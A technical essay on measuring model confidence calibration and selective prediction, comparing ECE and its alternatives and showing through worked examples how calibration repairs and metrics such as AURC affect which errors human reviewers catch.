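In a task with several possible labels, the standard ECE uses only the probability of the label the model chose. Nixon and colleagues object that this ignores the other probabilities, even though a physician may care about the second or third most likely disease. ECE also pools all the labels, so overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another.

Nixon and colleagues show how much this matters using histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of past predictions with similar confidence. They applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes of object, once for all the classes together and once for each class separately.

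| Measure (lower is better) | No repair | Repair for all classes together | Repair for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed for each class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

The class-by-class repair scores worse than no repair on ordinary ECE, but best of the three on the class-by-class measure. Each repair scores best on the measure that resembles it, so the table doesn't show which is really better. This flaw matters much less when an LLM gives one answer and one confidence, because there are no other class probabilities to ignore.

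A more serious flaw for human review is that ECE is an average, so it can stay low despite a small group of very overconfident answers. The last block of the original score A has 20 errors at a confidence of 0.96. If ten of those errors had received 0.999 instead, they would be the last answers anyone reviewed, but ECE with ten equal-width bins would rise from zero to only 0.0004. Even in a bin of their own, the ten answers could add at most 0.01, because they make up 1% of the sample.

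In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) make the related objection that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, a gap of 0.05 means that 50% of answers are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many errors as the user was led to expect.

### Better bins, or none

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias of ECE using simulated models with known calibration error. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, drew artificial samples from the curves, and compared the estimates with the true error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

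Their own estimator, ECE-sweep, starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They tested it on the practical task of choosing the best of three calibration repairs for each of the ten classifiers. Standard ECE identified the best repair for three classifiers and ECE-sweep for seven. However, they determined the best repair from fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence, and ECE-sweep is based on the same assumption. The comparison may therefore favor ECE-sweep, and ten classifiers is a small sample. The method is still used for LLMs, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

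Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps, because random variation inflates the average squared gap by exactly the variance of the estimate. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, a debiased estimator of this kind did better than ECE-sweep when calibration was perfect but worse on realistic models, especially with small samples. For absolute gaps, the corrections in *Simple, general strategies* remove much of the bias when it is large, but can slightly increase the average error when the bias is small.

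Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues at Meta measure miscalibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. Their measure is the difference between the highest and lowest points of this total, which equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any unbroken range of scores. The method has no setting to choose and no noise floor, but errors still cancel in the running total if the model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at nearby ones.

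### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain why no choice of bins can completely solve the problem. They adapt an earlier theorem to the version of ECE that averages squared gaps, and show that any method of estimating it has an average estimate that is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 for some relationship between confidence and accuracy. Here c is any confidence value strictly inside a range where the score can take every value. For c = 0.5, the error is at least 0.125, however large the sample.

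A continuous score almost never takes the same value twice, so an analyst typically sees only one outcome at each score. Suppose half the answers with scores very close to 0.5 are correct. Each answer may have had an even chance of being right, in which case the score is calibrated. Or accuracy may jump between 0% and 100% from one score to the next, in which case the score is badly wrong everywhere. The data look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

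This result doesn't apply to a score with few distinct values, such as the eight that one small model produced in the study by Alves and Vermeersch. An analyst can count the correct answers at each value, so the only error left is sampling noise.

For continuous scores, Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence, computes each answer's outcome minus its confidence, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and divides the sum of the products by the number of answers. If the score is calibrated, each difference averages zero, and so does the product of two neighbouring differences, because the outcomes are independent. When two neighbours are miscalibrated in the same direction, the product is positive on average. For instance, if both have a confidence of 0.90 but a true accuracy of 0.80, the product averages (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01, the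 squared gap.

This removes the choice of bins and the upward bias. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is close to that error if accuracy doesn't fluctuate too much. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the stated confidence. With 25 cycles, the true squared error is 0.04. An estimate with ten bins would be at most 0.016 however large the sample, while rankECE would average at least 0.0379 with 10,000 answers. RankECE was also closer to the reference value than binned estimates were for four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, although that reference value was a debiased binned estimate from a larger sample.

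The method covers only squared error and two outcomes, and its estimate can be far too low if accuracy fluctuates quickly. It is also poor at detecting simple, uniform miscalibration. For example, if 1,000 answers have confidence near 0.90 and 85% are correct, the squared gap is 0.0025. The paper's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.003 for a calibrated score of this kind, so a test would usually miss the problem. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would easily reveal it, because that difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

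### Testing a correction on held-out answers

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the checked answers into five parts and use four of them to train a correction, a small model that predicts accuracy from the confidence score. They then use the correction to judge whether each stated confidence in the fifth part is too high or too low. An answer contributes confidence minus outcome if its confidence is judged too high, and outcome minus confidence if it is judged too low. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, and the average contribution is the estimate.

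Suppose the model states 0.95 for answers that are right 90% of the time. The contributions average 0.05, the true gap, if the correction lowers this confidence, and −0.05 if it wrongly raises it. A poor correction can therefore only lower the estimate on average. Ordinary ECE in effect uses the same answers to find the gaps and to measure them, so it counts some noise as miscalibration.

V-ECE also handles all the class probabilities in a task with many labels, and for two outcomes it can split the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. Berta and colleagues tested it on real classifiers, with artificial outcomes drawn from a known calibration curve. For tasks with two outcomes and absolute gaps, most estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.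 For tasks with more than two labels, V-ECE was the most accurate method tested.

Its advantage is less clear for the ordinary ECE of a single confidence score. In the two-outcome trials, the typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value, and its accuracy was statistically tied with that of ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. The methods that reuse the same data were also better at ranking models by calibration error, which is what the manager would want to do. A bias that affects every model in a similar way does little harm to a ranking. Computing time is a minor drawback, at about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop. The test is also limited because another machine-learning model produced the "true" calibration curves.

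### Giving confident errors more weight

Neither rankECE nor V-ECE, as usually computed, gives extra weight to confident errors. Martin-Maroto and colleagues designed the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) for this purpose:

CSR = (1/N) × the sum, over all wrong answers, of 1 / (1 − confidence).

An answer with a confidence of 0.99 should be wrong one time in 100, so an error there counts as 100, while an error at 0.50 counts as 2. For a perfectly calibrated score, the counts add up to N and the ratio is 1. A ratio of 10 means that, with a calibrated score, it would take a sample ten times as large to produce errors like these.

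The original score A has a CSR of exactly 1. Moving ten of its errors from 0.96 to 0.999 raises the CSR to 10.75 but the binned ECE by only 0.0004. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, given at least one error, one can construct a score with an ECE below 1/N and a CSR above any chosen number.

They also computed the CSR on 15 real datasets, before and after two common calibration repairs, and compared each value with the random variation expected under perfect calibration. Without repair, the CSR was more than three standard deviations too high on two datasets. After isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase from raw scores to probabilities, it was that high on ten datasets. After Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, it was that high on none. Isotonic regression can assign a probability of 1 to a group of scores if every past example in the group was positive, which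 makes any later error there extremely overconfident.

The ratio is unstable because it focuses on confident errors. When scores are close to 1, a single error can dominate the result. In one simulated set of scores with perfect calibration, the standard deviation of the ratio averaged 12.6. The ratio is infinite if any wrong answer has a confidence of 1. It therefore can't be used on the raw confidence of models that are sometimes wrong at 100%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the test by Dai and Wang. An analyst has to cap such values first, and the cap affects the ratio. Underconfidence elsewhere in the scores can also bring a high ratio back towards 1.

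Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert the ratio into a "risk probability", but the name is misleading. A value of 99% means that a calibrated score would rarely produce a ratio this high, not that the score has a 99% chance of being overconfident.

### A perfect estimate would still measure calibration

Suppose the manager could learn the true calibration error without noise or bins. If the block accuracies in the example are the long-run ones, scores A, B and C all have a true error of zero and a CSR of 1. With 50 reviews, however, A still catches 40 errors, B catches 20 and C catches an average of five.

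*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that an uninformative score like C can have an ECE of zero, the same as an ideal score that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC, which measures ranking, alongside ECE.

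## What better calibration changes in a review queue

Scores A, B and C show that equally well-calibrated scores can produce very different review queues. Scores with very different calibration errors can also produce the same queue.

Suppose the manager squares every confidence that score A assigns. The four blocks now have confidences of 0.04, 0.751, 0.871 and 0.922, but their accuracies are still 0.20, 0.867, 0.933 and 0.96. The ECE rises from zero to about 0.063. With 50 reviews, the staff still catch 40 errors, because they read the same 50 answers as before.

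As Gulati and Wunder pointed out, the same holds for any strictly increasing function f. If one answer's score s₁ is lower than another's score s₂, then f(s₁) < f(s₂), and tied answers stay tied, so every answer keeps its place in the queue. Whatever the review budget, people read the same answers, catch the same errors and leave the same residual risk. Metrics that depend only on the order, such as error-detection AUROC, also stay the same.

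Some repairs use more information than the confidence score, however, and these can change the queue.

### Repairs that change the order

A model that answers yes-or-no questions by computing a probability p of "yes" has confidence p when it answers yes and 1 − p when it answers no. Recalibrating p with an increasing function can therefore change how the answers rank by confidence, even though it preserves how they rank by p.

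One such repair adds a constant to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the right correction if, for example, "yes" cases have become rarer since training but otherwise look the same. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds has this effect on two outputs:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Confidence before | 0.70 (in "no") | 0.75 (in "yes") |
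| Probability of "yes" after | 0.136 | 0.525 |
| Confidence after | 0.864 (in "no") | 0.525 (in "yes") |

The model gives the same answers as before, but it is now less confident in the second output than in the first. If the corrected probabilities are accurate, then with 100 outputs of each type and 100 reviews, staff would catch about 48 errors in the new order, compared with about 14 in the old one.

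Temperature scaling can't cause such a reversal when there are only two classes. It divides the log-odds by a constant, so the output closest to 0.5 stays closest. The earlier statement that temperature scaling never changes the ranking holds for two classes and for a single confidence score, but not for three or more classes.

With several classes, temperature scaling can change the order of a review queue. It raises each class probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take two outputs with class probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). A reviewer would see the second one first because its top probability is lower. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and after rescaling the top ones are 0.51 and 0.63, so the reviewer would now see the first output first. Its two highest probabilities stay close after squaring,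 while the second output's two lower probabilities shrink relative to its top one.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar example but argues that such reversals are extremely rare, because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument isn't convincing, because a pair can stay reversed over a wide range of temperatures after crossing. In the example above, the order is reversed at every temperature below about 0.87. The number of reversals in practice depends on how far the fitted temperature is from 1 and how much the runner-up probabilities vary. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which temperature scaling slightly improved the ranking.

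An analyst can also fit separate calibration corrections for different groups of outputs, such as answers to medical and legal questions. Each group may then keep its own order while the order of the combined queue changes.

Other repairs damage the order by creating ties. Histogram binning, for instance, gives every answer in a bin the same confidence. Suppose an analyst applies it to score A with five bins of 200 answers each. The first bin contains A's first two blocks, with 60 errors, so all 200 answers get a confidence of 0.70. The score is still perfectly calibrated, but the staff now pick 50 of these 200 answers at random and catch an average of 15 errors instead of 40. Isotonic regression can also create large groups of tied answers. Analysts can avoid this problem by using the repaired score as a probability and the original score to order the queue.

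### Experiments with calibration repairs

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested calibration repairs on models that classify code. They trained seven models to detect vulnerable functions and to predict whether a program would work or fail in one of three ways. For each model, they computed 13 confidence and uncertainty signals and applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They fitted every repair on validation data and evaluated it on a separate test set.

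For CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of an entropy-based signal on vulnerability detection from 12.9% to about 2.2%. The quality of the ranking, which Rathnasuriya and Yang measured as the accuracy of accepted predictions averaged over all rejection rates, stayed near 0.754. As they point out, strictly increasing repairs cannot change this figure, and isotonic regression can change it only through ties. The experiment therefore confirms the proof above, but it doesn't show whether well-calibrated models tend to rank their errors well.

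Another of their signals, mutual information, is close to a real version of score C. It measures how much a model's predictions disagree when it processes the same input several times. On defect prediction, isotonic regression reduced this signal's ECE for CodeBERT from 72.13% to 0.10%. Its ranking figure was 0.772 to 0.843 across the models, compared with 0.915 to 0.928 for the strongest signals. Rejecting predictions in random order would on average give a figure equal to the model's accuracy, which was 0.844 for CodeBERT, so mutual information was no better than chance at putting CodeBERT's errors first, despite having almost no measured calibration error.

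*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports a case where temperature scaling made calibration worse and left error detection unchanged. The model marked blood-vessel pixels in photographs of the retina. The researcher fitted a temperature on four images and tested it on 20 others. With MC dropout, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043, and error-detection AUROC stayed at 0.722. With a second method, which compares the model's predictions for flipped and rotated copies of an image, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.039 and AUROC stayed at 0.881.

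The study's explanation for the constant AUROC, that temperature scaling is an increasing function, is incomplete. The uncertainty scores measured disagreement between several predictions for the same pixel, and rescaling each prediction could change which pixels have the most disagreement. An AUROC identical to three decimals suggests that the temperature was never applied to the predictions behind these scores, in which case the AUROC could not have changed. The ECE figures are also in doubt, because another passage gives 0.038 both before and after scaling for MC dropout.

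Rabanser and Papernot compared repairs with methods that produce a different score. They define the selective-classification gap as how far the accuracy of the accepted outputs falls below what a perfect ranking would reach at the same coverage. In the running example, the gap after 50 reviews is 1.1 percentage points for score A, 3.2 for B and 4.7 for C.

They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

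- noise that makes some correct labels unpredictable,
- the limits of the model,
- errors in the ranking,
- random variation in a finite sample,
- practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data.

Recalibrating scores with an increasing function does not change the ranking term. The decomposition is less useful for estimating how much each cause contributes to a particular gap, because the terms only give an upper limit and a single change, such as using a larger model, can affect several of them.

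The experiment used networks of three sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, even though having so many classes could have allowed reversals. Ensembles of five separately trained networks improved calibration and reduced the gap the most. A method can therefore improve both when it adds information about which predictions are wrong. Ensembles add this information because their members tend to disagree on difficult images.

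### A larger model with a higher ECE

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, compare models rather than repairs. They trained language models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. They then tested the models on about 305,000 questions with a single correct answer, mostly medical and general. The table includes AURC, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all coverages. The last column follows from the reported accuracies and the identity for residual risk.

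| Model size | Accuracy | ECE | AURC (lower is better) | Error capture at a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 0.27% | 3.40% | 65% |
| 2 billion | 84.1% | 0.64% | 3.08% | 66% |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 1.00% | 2.52% | 70% |

A manager who chose by ECE would pick the smallest model, which makes the most errors and sends the smallest share of them to review. The largest model's AURC is lower partly because it makes fewer errors, but its ranking is also better. Yan and Guo subtracted the AURC that a perfect ranking would have at each model's accuracy, which left 1.89% for the smallest model and 1.48% for the largest.

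It would be wrong to conclude that larger models rank better at the expense of calibration. The largest model had a lower ECE than the smallest in three of the four subject areas:

| ECE by subject | General | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.68% | 1.12% | 4.05% | 2.45% |
| 4 billion | 2.91% | 0.25% | 2.02% | 1.65% |

The smallest model's overall ECE of 0.27% is lower than its ECE in any one subject. It was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, so the errors cancelled within the bins. Yan and Guo also trained a second family of models that can extract names and other phrases from text, and overall ECE in that family fell with size, from 0.43% to 0.14%. They trained each model only once, and the smallest model in the table had a different training objective from the other two. The comparison is therefore weak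 evidence about how calibration changes with size, but it is good evidence that choosing a model by its pooled ECE can lead to the wrong choice.

### The case for calibration in intensive care

The strongest opposing evidence comes from medicine. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. The models used patient records, chest X-rays or both, and deferred their most uncertain predictions to a doctor.

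Deferral often made the results worse. The best basic model, MedFuse, had an average AUROC of 0.739 for telling patients with a condition from those without it when it deferred no patients. Its selective AUROC, which summarises the same measure as the model defers more patients, was only 0.705. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to calibration errors that depend on the class. The models were often confident when wrong and uncertain when right, particularly for rare conditions, and the low overall ECE hid this.

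They also tried three ways to improve MedFuse. One, loss-upweighting, gives more weight during training to mistakes on patients with a rare condition. Another, group-aware priors, is a training method designed to improve results for under-represented groups.

| Version of MedFuse | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
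| Loss-upweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |
| Group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.31 |

The ECE figures are presumably percentages. The temperature scaling results fit the arithmetic, since each prediction has only two possible answers. Both training methods improved selective AUROC but made overall ECE worse, so the study doesn't support choosing a model by its overall ECE, even though it attributes the failure to miscalibration. The differences in selective AUROC are also modest compared with the spread around these averages, about 0.1 in either direction.

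Loss-upweighting can reorder patients in the same way as the log-odds shift described earlier. If missing a patient with the condition counts four times as much in training, a well-fitted model multiplies the odds of the condition by four. A patient with a 20% chance of having it then gets a predicted probability of 50% and moves to the front of the queue. That probability is badly calibrated, but a doctor may well want to see this patient first.

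Selective AUROC is a poor guide to how many errors the doctors would catch, however. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model divides 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Probability of the condition | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 |

A model predicts that none of 1,000 patients has a condition, and it is wrong about 90 of them. If doctors review the 100 least confident predictions, they catch 40 errors, more than four times as many as they would expect to catch by reviewing 100 at random. But AUROC falls from 0.79 for all the patients to 0.69 for the 900 who remain, because the patients most clearly at risk are no longer included.

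Now multiply the odds by four. The probabilities become 0.73, 0.31 and 0.08, so the model predicts the condition for the whole first group and makes 110 errors in total. The least confident predictions are now in the middle group, where 100 reviews catch only ten errors on average. AUROC among the remaining patients rises to 0.80. By selective AUROC, the second model is much better at deferring patients, although the doctors catch a quarter as many errors. (It does miss fewer patients with the condition, 40 instead of 50 after review, but it also releases 60 false alarms.)

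The clinical results therefore don't show that better calibration would have helped doctors catch more errors. The concern is still sound, because a model whose probabilities are wrong in different ways for different classes can rank its errors in the wrong order. The results from code models don't contradict this, because Rathnasuriya and Yang only changed the values of existing scores, while the clinical problem concerns differences between classes that the original score missed.

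Score C is calibrated overall but not within groups. It assigns 0.90 to every answer, which matches the average accuracy, but only 20% of the 50 answers in A's first block are correct. If an analyst could identify A's blocks and correct C within each one, C would become A, and 50 reviews would catch 40 errors instead of five.

Multicalibration means calibration across many overlapping groups. Rabanser and Papernot connect it to a practical test, in which a second model learns to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong, using the inputs and the first model's internal features. If the second model predicts errors better than the original confidence does, the confidence ranking can still improve. In their experiments, only the ensembles and one special training method produced models that could reliably predict their own errors.

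### Fixed thresholds and Chow's rule

Calibration matters more when the organisation acts on the confidence value itself. Chow's rule, the usual theoretical basis for a fixed threshold, is the cost rule from the first section without its allowance for reviewers' mistakes. Under Chow's rule, review is worthwhile when an output's chance of being wrong, 1 − q, exceeds c/L, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

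If an error costs ten times as much as a review, people should check every answer with confidence below 0.90. The next table applies this threshold to score A and two distorted versions of it. Taking the square root makes the score overconfident, and squaring makes it underconfident. The total cost counts each review as 1 and each released error as 10.

| Version of score A | ECE | Answers reviewed | Errors released | Residual risk | Total cost |
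|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.042 | 50 | 60 | 6.3% | 650 |
| Original | 0 | 200 | 40 | 5.0% | 600 |
| Squared | 0.063 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 700 |

All three versions produce the same queue, but with a fixed threshold the workload varies tenfold. A manager who switched to a more confident model with the same ranking might see the workload fall from 200 reviews to 50 and think the answers had improved, when staff were actually releasing 20 more errors.

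The original version has the lowest loss because its probabilities are accurate. Calibration lets Chow's rule find the best cutoff for a given score, but it doesn't improve the score. With the same threshold, the calibrated score B has a loss of 500, because 200 reviews leave 30 errors. Score C has a loss of 1,000 whether people review every answer or none.

An organisation can also choose a threshold without calibrating the score first. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend setting a maximum error rate for accepted predictions, then using checked validation data to find the threshold that accepts as many predictions as possible within that limit. Analysts should then test this threshold on new data without adjusting it. This method doesn't require treating the raw score as a probability, but the threshold becomes unreliable if the scores or the error rates change.

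Thresholds estimated from past data are also uncertain. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the actual coverage differs from the target c by roughly √(c(1 − c)/m) when an analyst sets the threshold from m past outputs. With a 95% target and 1,000 outputs, the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a threshold intended to send 5% of answers to review could easily send 4.3% or 5.7% in the long run. If staff can read exactly 50 answers, giving them the 50 lowest-scoring answers is simpler than setting a threshold.

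### Combining queues from different models

Suppose the same staff are responsible for 1,000 answers from each of two models and can now check 250 answers in total. The first model uses score A, the second uses score B, and both scores are calibrated. Sorting all 2,000 answers by confidence puts A's first block at the front, followed by B's first two blocks. The staff catch 40 + 20 + 50 = 110 errors.

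Now suppose the second model understates its chance of error by a factor of four. The confidences of B's first two blocks rise from 0.60 and 0.667 to 0.90 and 0.917. The order within B stays the same, but A's second block, at 0.867, now comes before both of them. The 250 reviews cover A's first two blocks and B's first block, and catch 40 + 20 + 20 = 80 errors. The staff catch 30 fewer errors solely because a given confidence no longer corresponds to the same chance of error in A and B.

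A single model used in several subject areas can cause the same problem. Yan and Guo found that their smallest model, before temperature scaling, was overconfident by 3.0 percentage points on general questions but about right on average on medical ones. Using one temperature for all subjects reduced the pooled ECE from 1.07% to 0.28% and the overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 points, but it made the model underconfident by 1.1 points in medicine and 2.0 in finance. Reviewers using a shared queue would tend to see some medical and financial answers too early and some general answers too late. Yan and Guo therefore recommend a separate temperature for each subject when the subject is known.

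Calibration is also necessary when errors differ in cost and the queue has to combine probability with harm.

### Forecasting the errors in a batch

Calibrated scores also let a manager estimate how many errors a new batch contains before anyone checks it. The expected number is the sum of 1 − q over all the answers. For score A, the four blocks contribute 40, 20, 20 and 20, for a correct total of 100. If the errors are independent, the actual count in a similar batch would typically differ from this forecast by about eight.

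The distorted versions of score A give much worse forecasts, with 58 errors after taking the square root and 163 after squaring. On the sample used to measure ECE, the forecast can be wrong by at most N × ECE, where N is the number of answers. The squared score's forecast is off by exactly this limit, 1,000 × 0.063 = 63 errors, because its confidence is too low in every block. It would be off by less if confidence were too high in some blocks and too low in others.

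A manager can apply the same sum to part of a batch. According to score A, about 60 errors will remain after the first 50 answers are reviewed, and another 150 reviews will catch about 20 of them. These estimates help the manager decide whether more reviewers are worth the money, but they require accurate confidence within each part of the queue. A forecast for the whole batch only requires the average confidence to match the overall accuracy. Score C also gives the correct total of 100 errors, but it doesn't help reviewers find them.

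## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

Calibration error doesn't determine the order of a review queue, so researchers also measure the order itself. They usually plot a risk-coverage curve and summarise it by the area under the curve (AURC).

Coverage is the fraction of outputs that the system releases without review, so a review budget of 5% means a coverage of 95%. Selective risk is another name for the residual risk at a given coverage. The risk-coverage curve shows how this risk changes as people review more or fewer outputs.

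### From a sorted list to a curve

An analyst with a sample of checked outputs can draw the curve in three steps:

1. Sort the outputs from most to least confident.
2. At each position i in the list, count the errors so far and divide by i. This is the selective risk when the system releases only the i most confident outputs.
3. Plot this risk against the coverage, i/n, where n is the number of outputs.

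If five answers are ranked from most to least confident and the third and fifth are wrong, the selective risk is 0 for the first one or two answers, 1/3 for the first three, 1/4 for the first four and 2/5 for all five. The curve dips at the fourth answer because that answer is correct, so the one error so far is averaged over four answers instead of three.

The scores in the running example give these points:

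| Coverage | Reviews | Score A | Score B | Score C (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 50 | 6.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
| 85% | 150 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 200 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 10% |

Every curve for these answers ends at 10%, the error prevalence, because at full coverage the score no longer matters. Score C's curve is flat because its queue is in random order. The curves of A and B cross at 85% coverage.

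In practice, selective risk can also rise as coverage falls. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. One of them could reach a selective risk of 2% by answering only the 61.9% of images on which it was most confident. Another, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below 5% at any coverage. At low coverage, its selective risk rose as it answered fewer images, because its most confident predictions were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

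The cause was the confidence score rather than the classifier. Cattelan and Silva rescaled the raw outputs for each image to a common size before taking the largest one as the confidence. EfficientNet-V2-XL then reached 2% at 55.3% coverage without retraining.

### Averaging over every coverage

AURC is the average of the selective risks at all n positions:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ_i (errors among the i most confident outputs) / i.

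For the five answers above, it is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.197. Lower is better.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced the measure in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). They wanted a common way to judge confidence scores because some researchers used the Brier score and others used AUROC.

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk for a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. AURC therefore gives an organisation that reviews 95% of its outputs the same weight as one that reviews 5%.

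In the running example, AURC is 0.046 for score A, 0.027 for B and 0.100 for C. B has a lower AURC than A, although A catches twice as many errors with the staff's 50 reviews. Cattelan and Silva warn that AURC can't show such a reversal when two curves cross.

### Excess AURC and the effect of accuracy

A model that makes fewer errors tends to have a lower AURC, regardless of how good its confidence score is. A model that is wrong 5% of the time and ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 0.05, the same as a model that is wrong 30% of the time but ranks all its errors below its correct answers.

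Geifman and colleagues tried to solve this with excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. With a perfect ranking, the selective risk is zero until the system has released every correct output, and then it rises to the overall error rate r. The area under this ideal curve is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The ideal area was 0.048 for an image classifier with an error rate of about 29%, and it is 0.005 for the running example. Subtracting 0.005 leaves an excess of 0.041 for A and 0.022 for B. The subtraction was meant to make results comparable across problems.

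Excess AURC subtracts the area that no ranking could avoid, but it still depends on the error rate r. A random ranking has an AURC of r, so its excess AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.049 when 5% of outputs are wrong and 0.250 when 30% are wrong, about five times as high, even though the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

Researchers still use excess AURC. For example, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses it to measure how well language models withhold hallucinated answers.

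Another fix is to divide the excess by its value for a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. On this scale, score A gets 0.43, B gets 0.23 and C gets 1. Cattelan and Silva proposed a version of this, and *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a similar rescaling.

The extra step can change a conclusion. In Yan and Guo's comparison of language models, the largest model's excess AURC was 22% lower than the smallest model's. Dividing each model's excess AURC by the random value at its accuracy reduces the difference to about 7%, so most of the apparent improvement in ranking came from the largest model making fewer errors.

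A manager comparing several confidence scores for the same set of answers can use AURC, excess AURC or the rescaled version. The error rate is the same for every score, so all three metrics rank the scores in the same order.

### How much a single error weighs

An error at position j in the list, counting from the most confident, raises the selective risk at position j and at every later position. It adds 1/j to the first of these risks, 1/(j + 1) to the next, and so on down to 1/n. Averaged over all n positions, its contribution to AURC is

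(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n) ≈ (1/n) ln(n/j).

With 1,000 outputs, the contributions in thousandths are as follows. The last column anticipates AUGRC, the main alternative to AURC.

| Position of the error | Contribution to AURC | Contribution to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 950 (last one released after 50 reviews) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

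An error on the most confident output therefore counts more than 140 times as much as one at the boundary of a 5% review budget.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the same rule for an unlimited number of outputs. An error at a given confidence has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of outputs with confidence no higher than that. These weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with confident errors weighted more and unconfident errors weighted less. The most confident tenth of the outputs carries about a third of the total weight.

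In the running example, score A's AURC of 0.046 comes mostly from the 20 errors in its most confident block, which contribute 0.034. The 40 errors in its first block, which the staff would catch, contribute only 0.001.

Writing AURC as a weighted error rate also makes it possible to train models on it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same weights for language models.

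### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that these weights make AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. They set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the accuracy of the model and the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
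- It should measure ranking quality by the number of swaps needed to reach a perfect order, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
- It should work with other measures of error than right or wrong, such as those used for labelling the pixels of an image.

In their view, AURC fails the second and third requirements. AUROC does not measure how accurate the model is, and the Brier score requires probabilities and combines ranking and calibration in one score.

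Their demonstration uses three rankings of 20 predictions. The second has the same accuracy and AUROC as the first but a better AURC, and the third has a better AURC than the first despite lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. The following rankings, constructed for illustration, show the same effect:

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
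| Second | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
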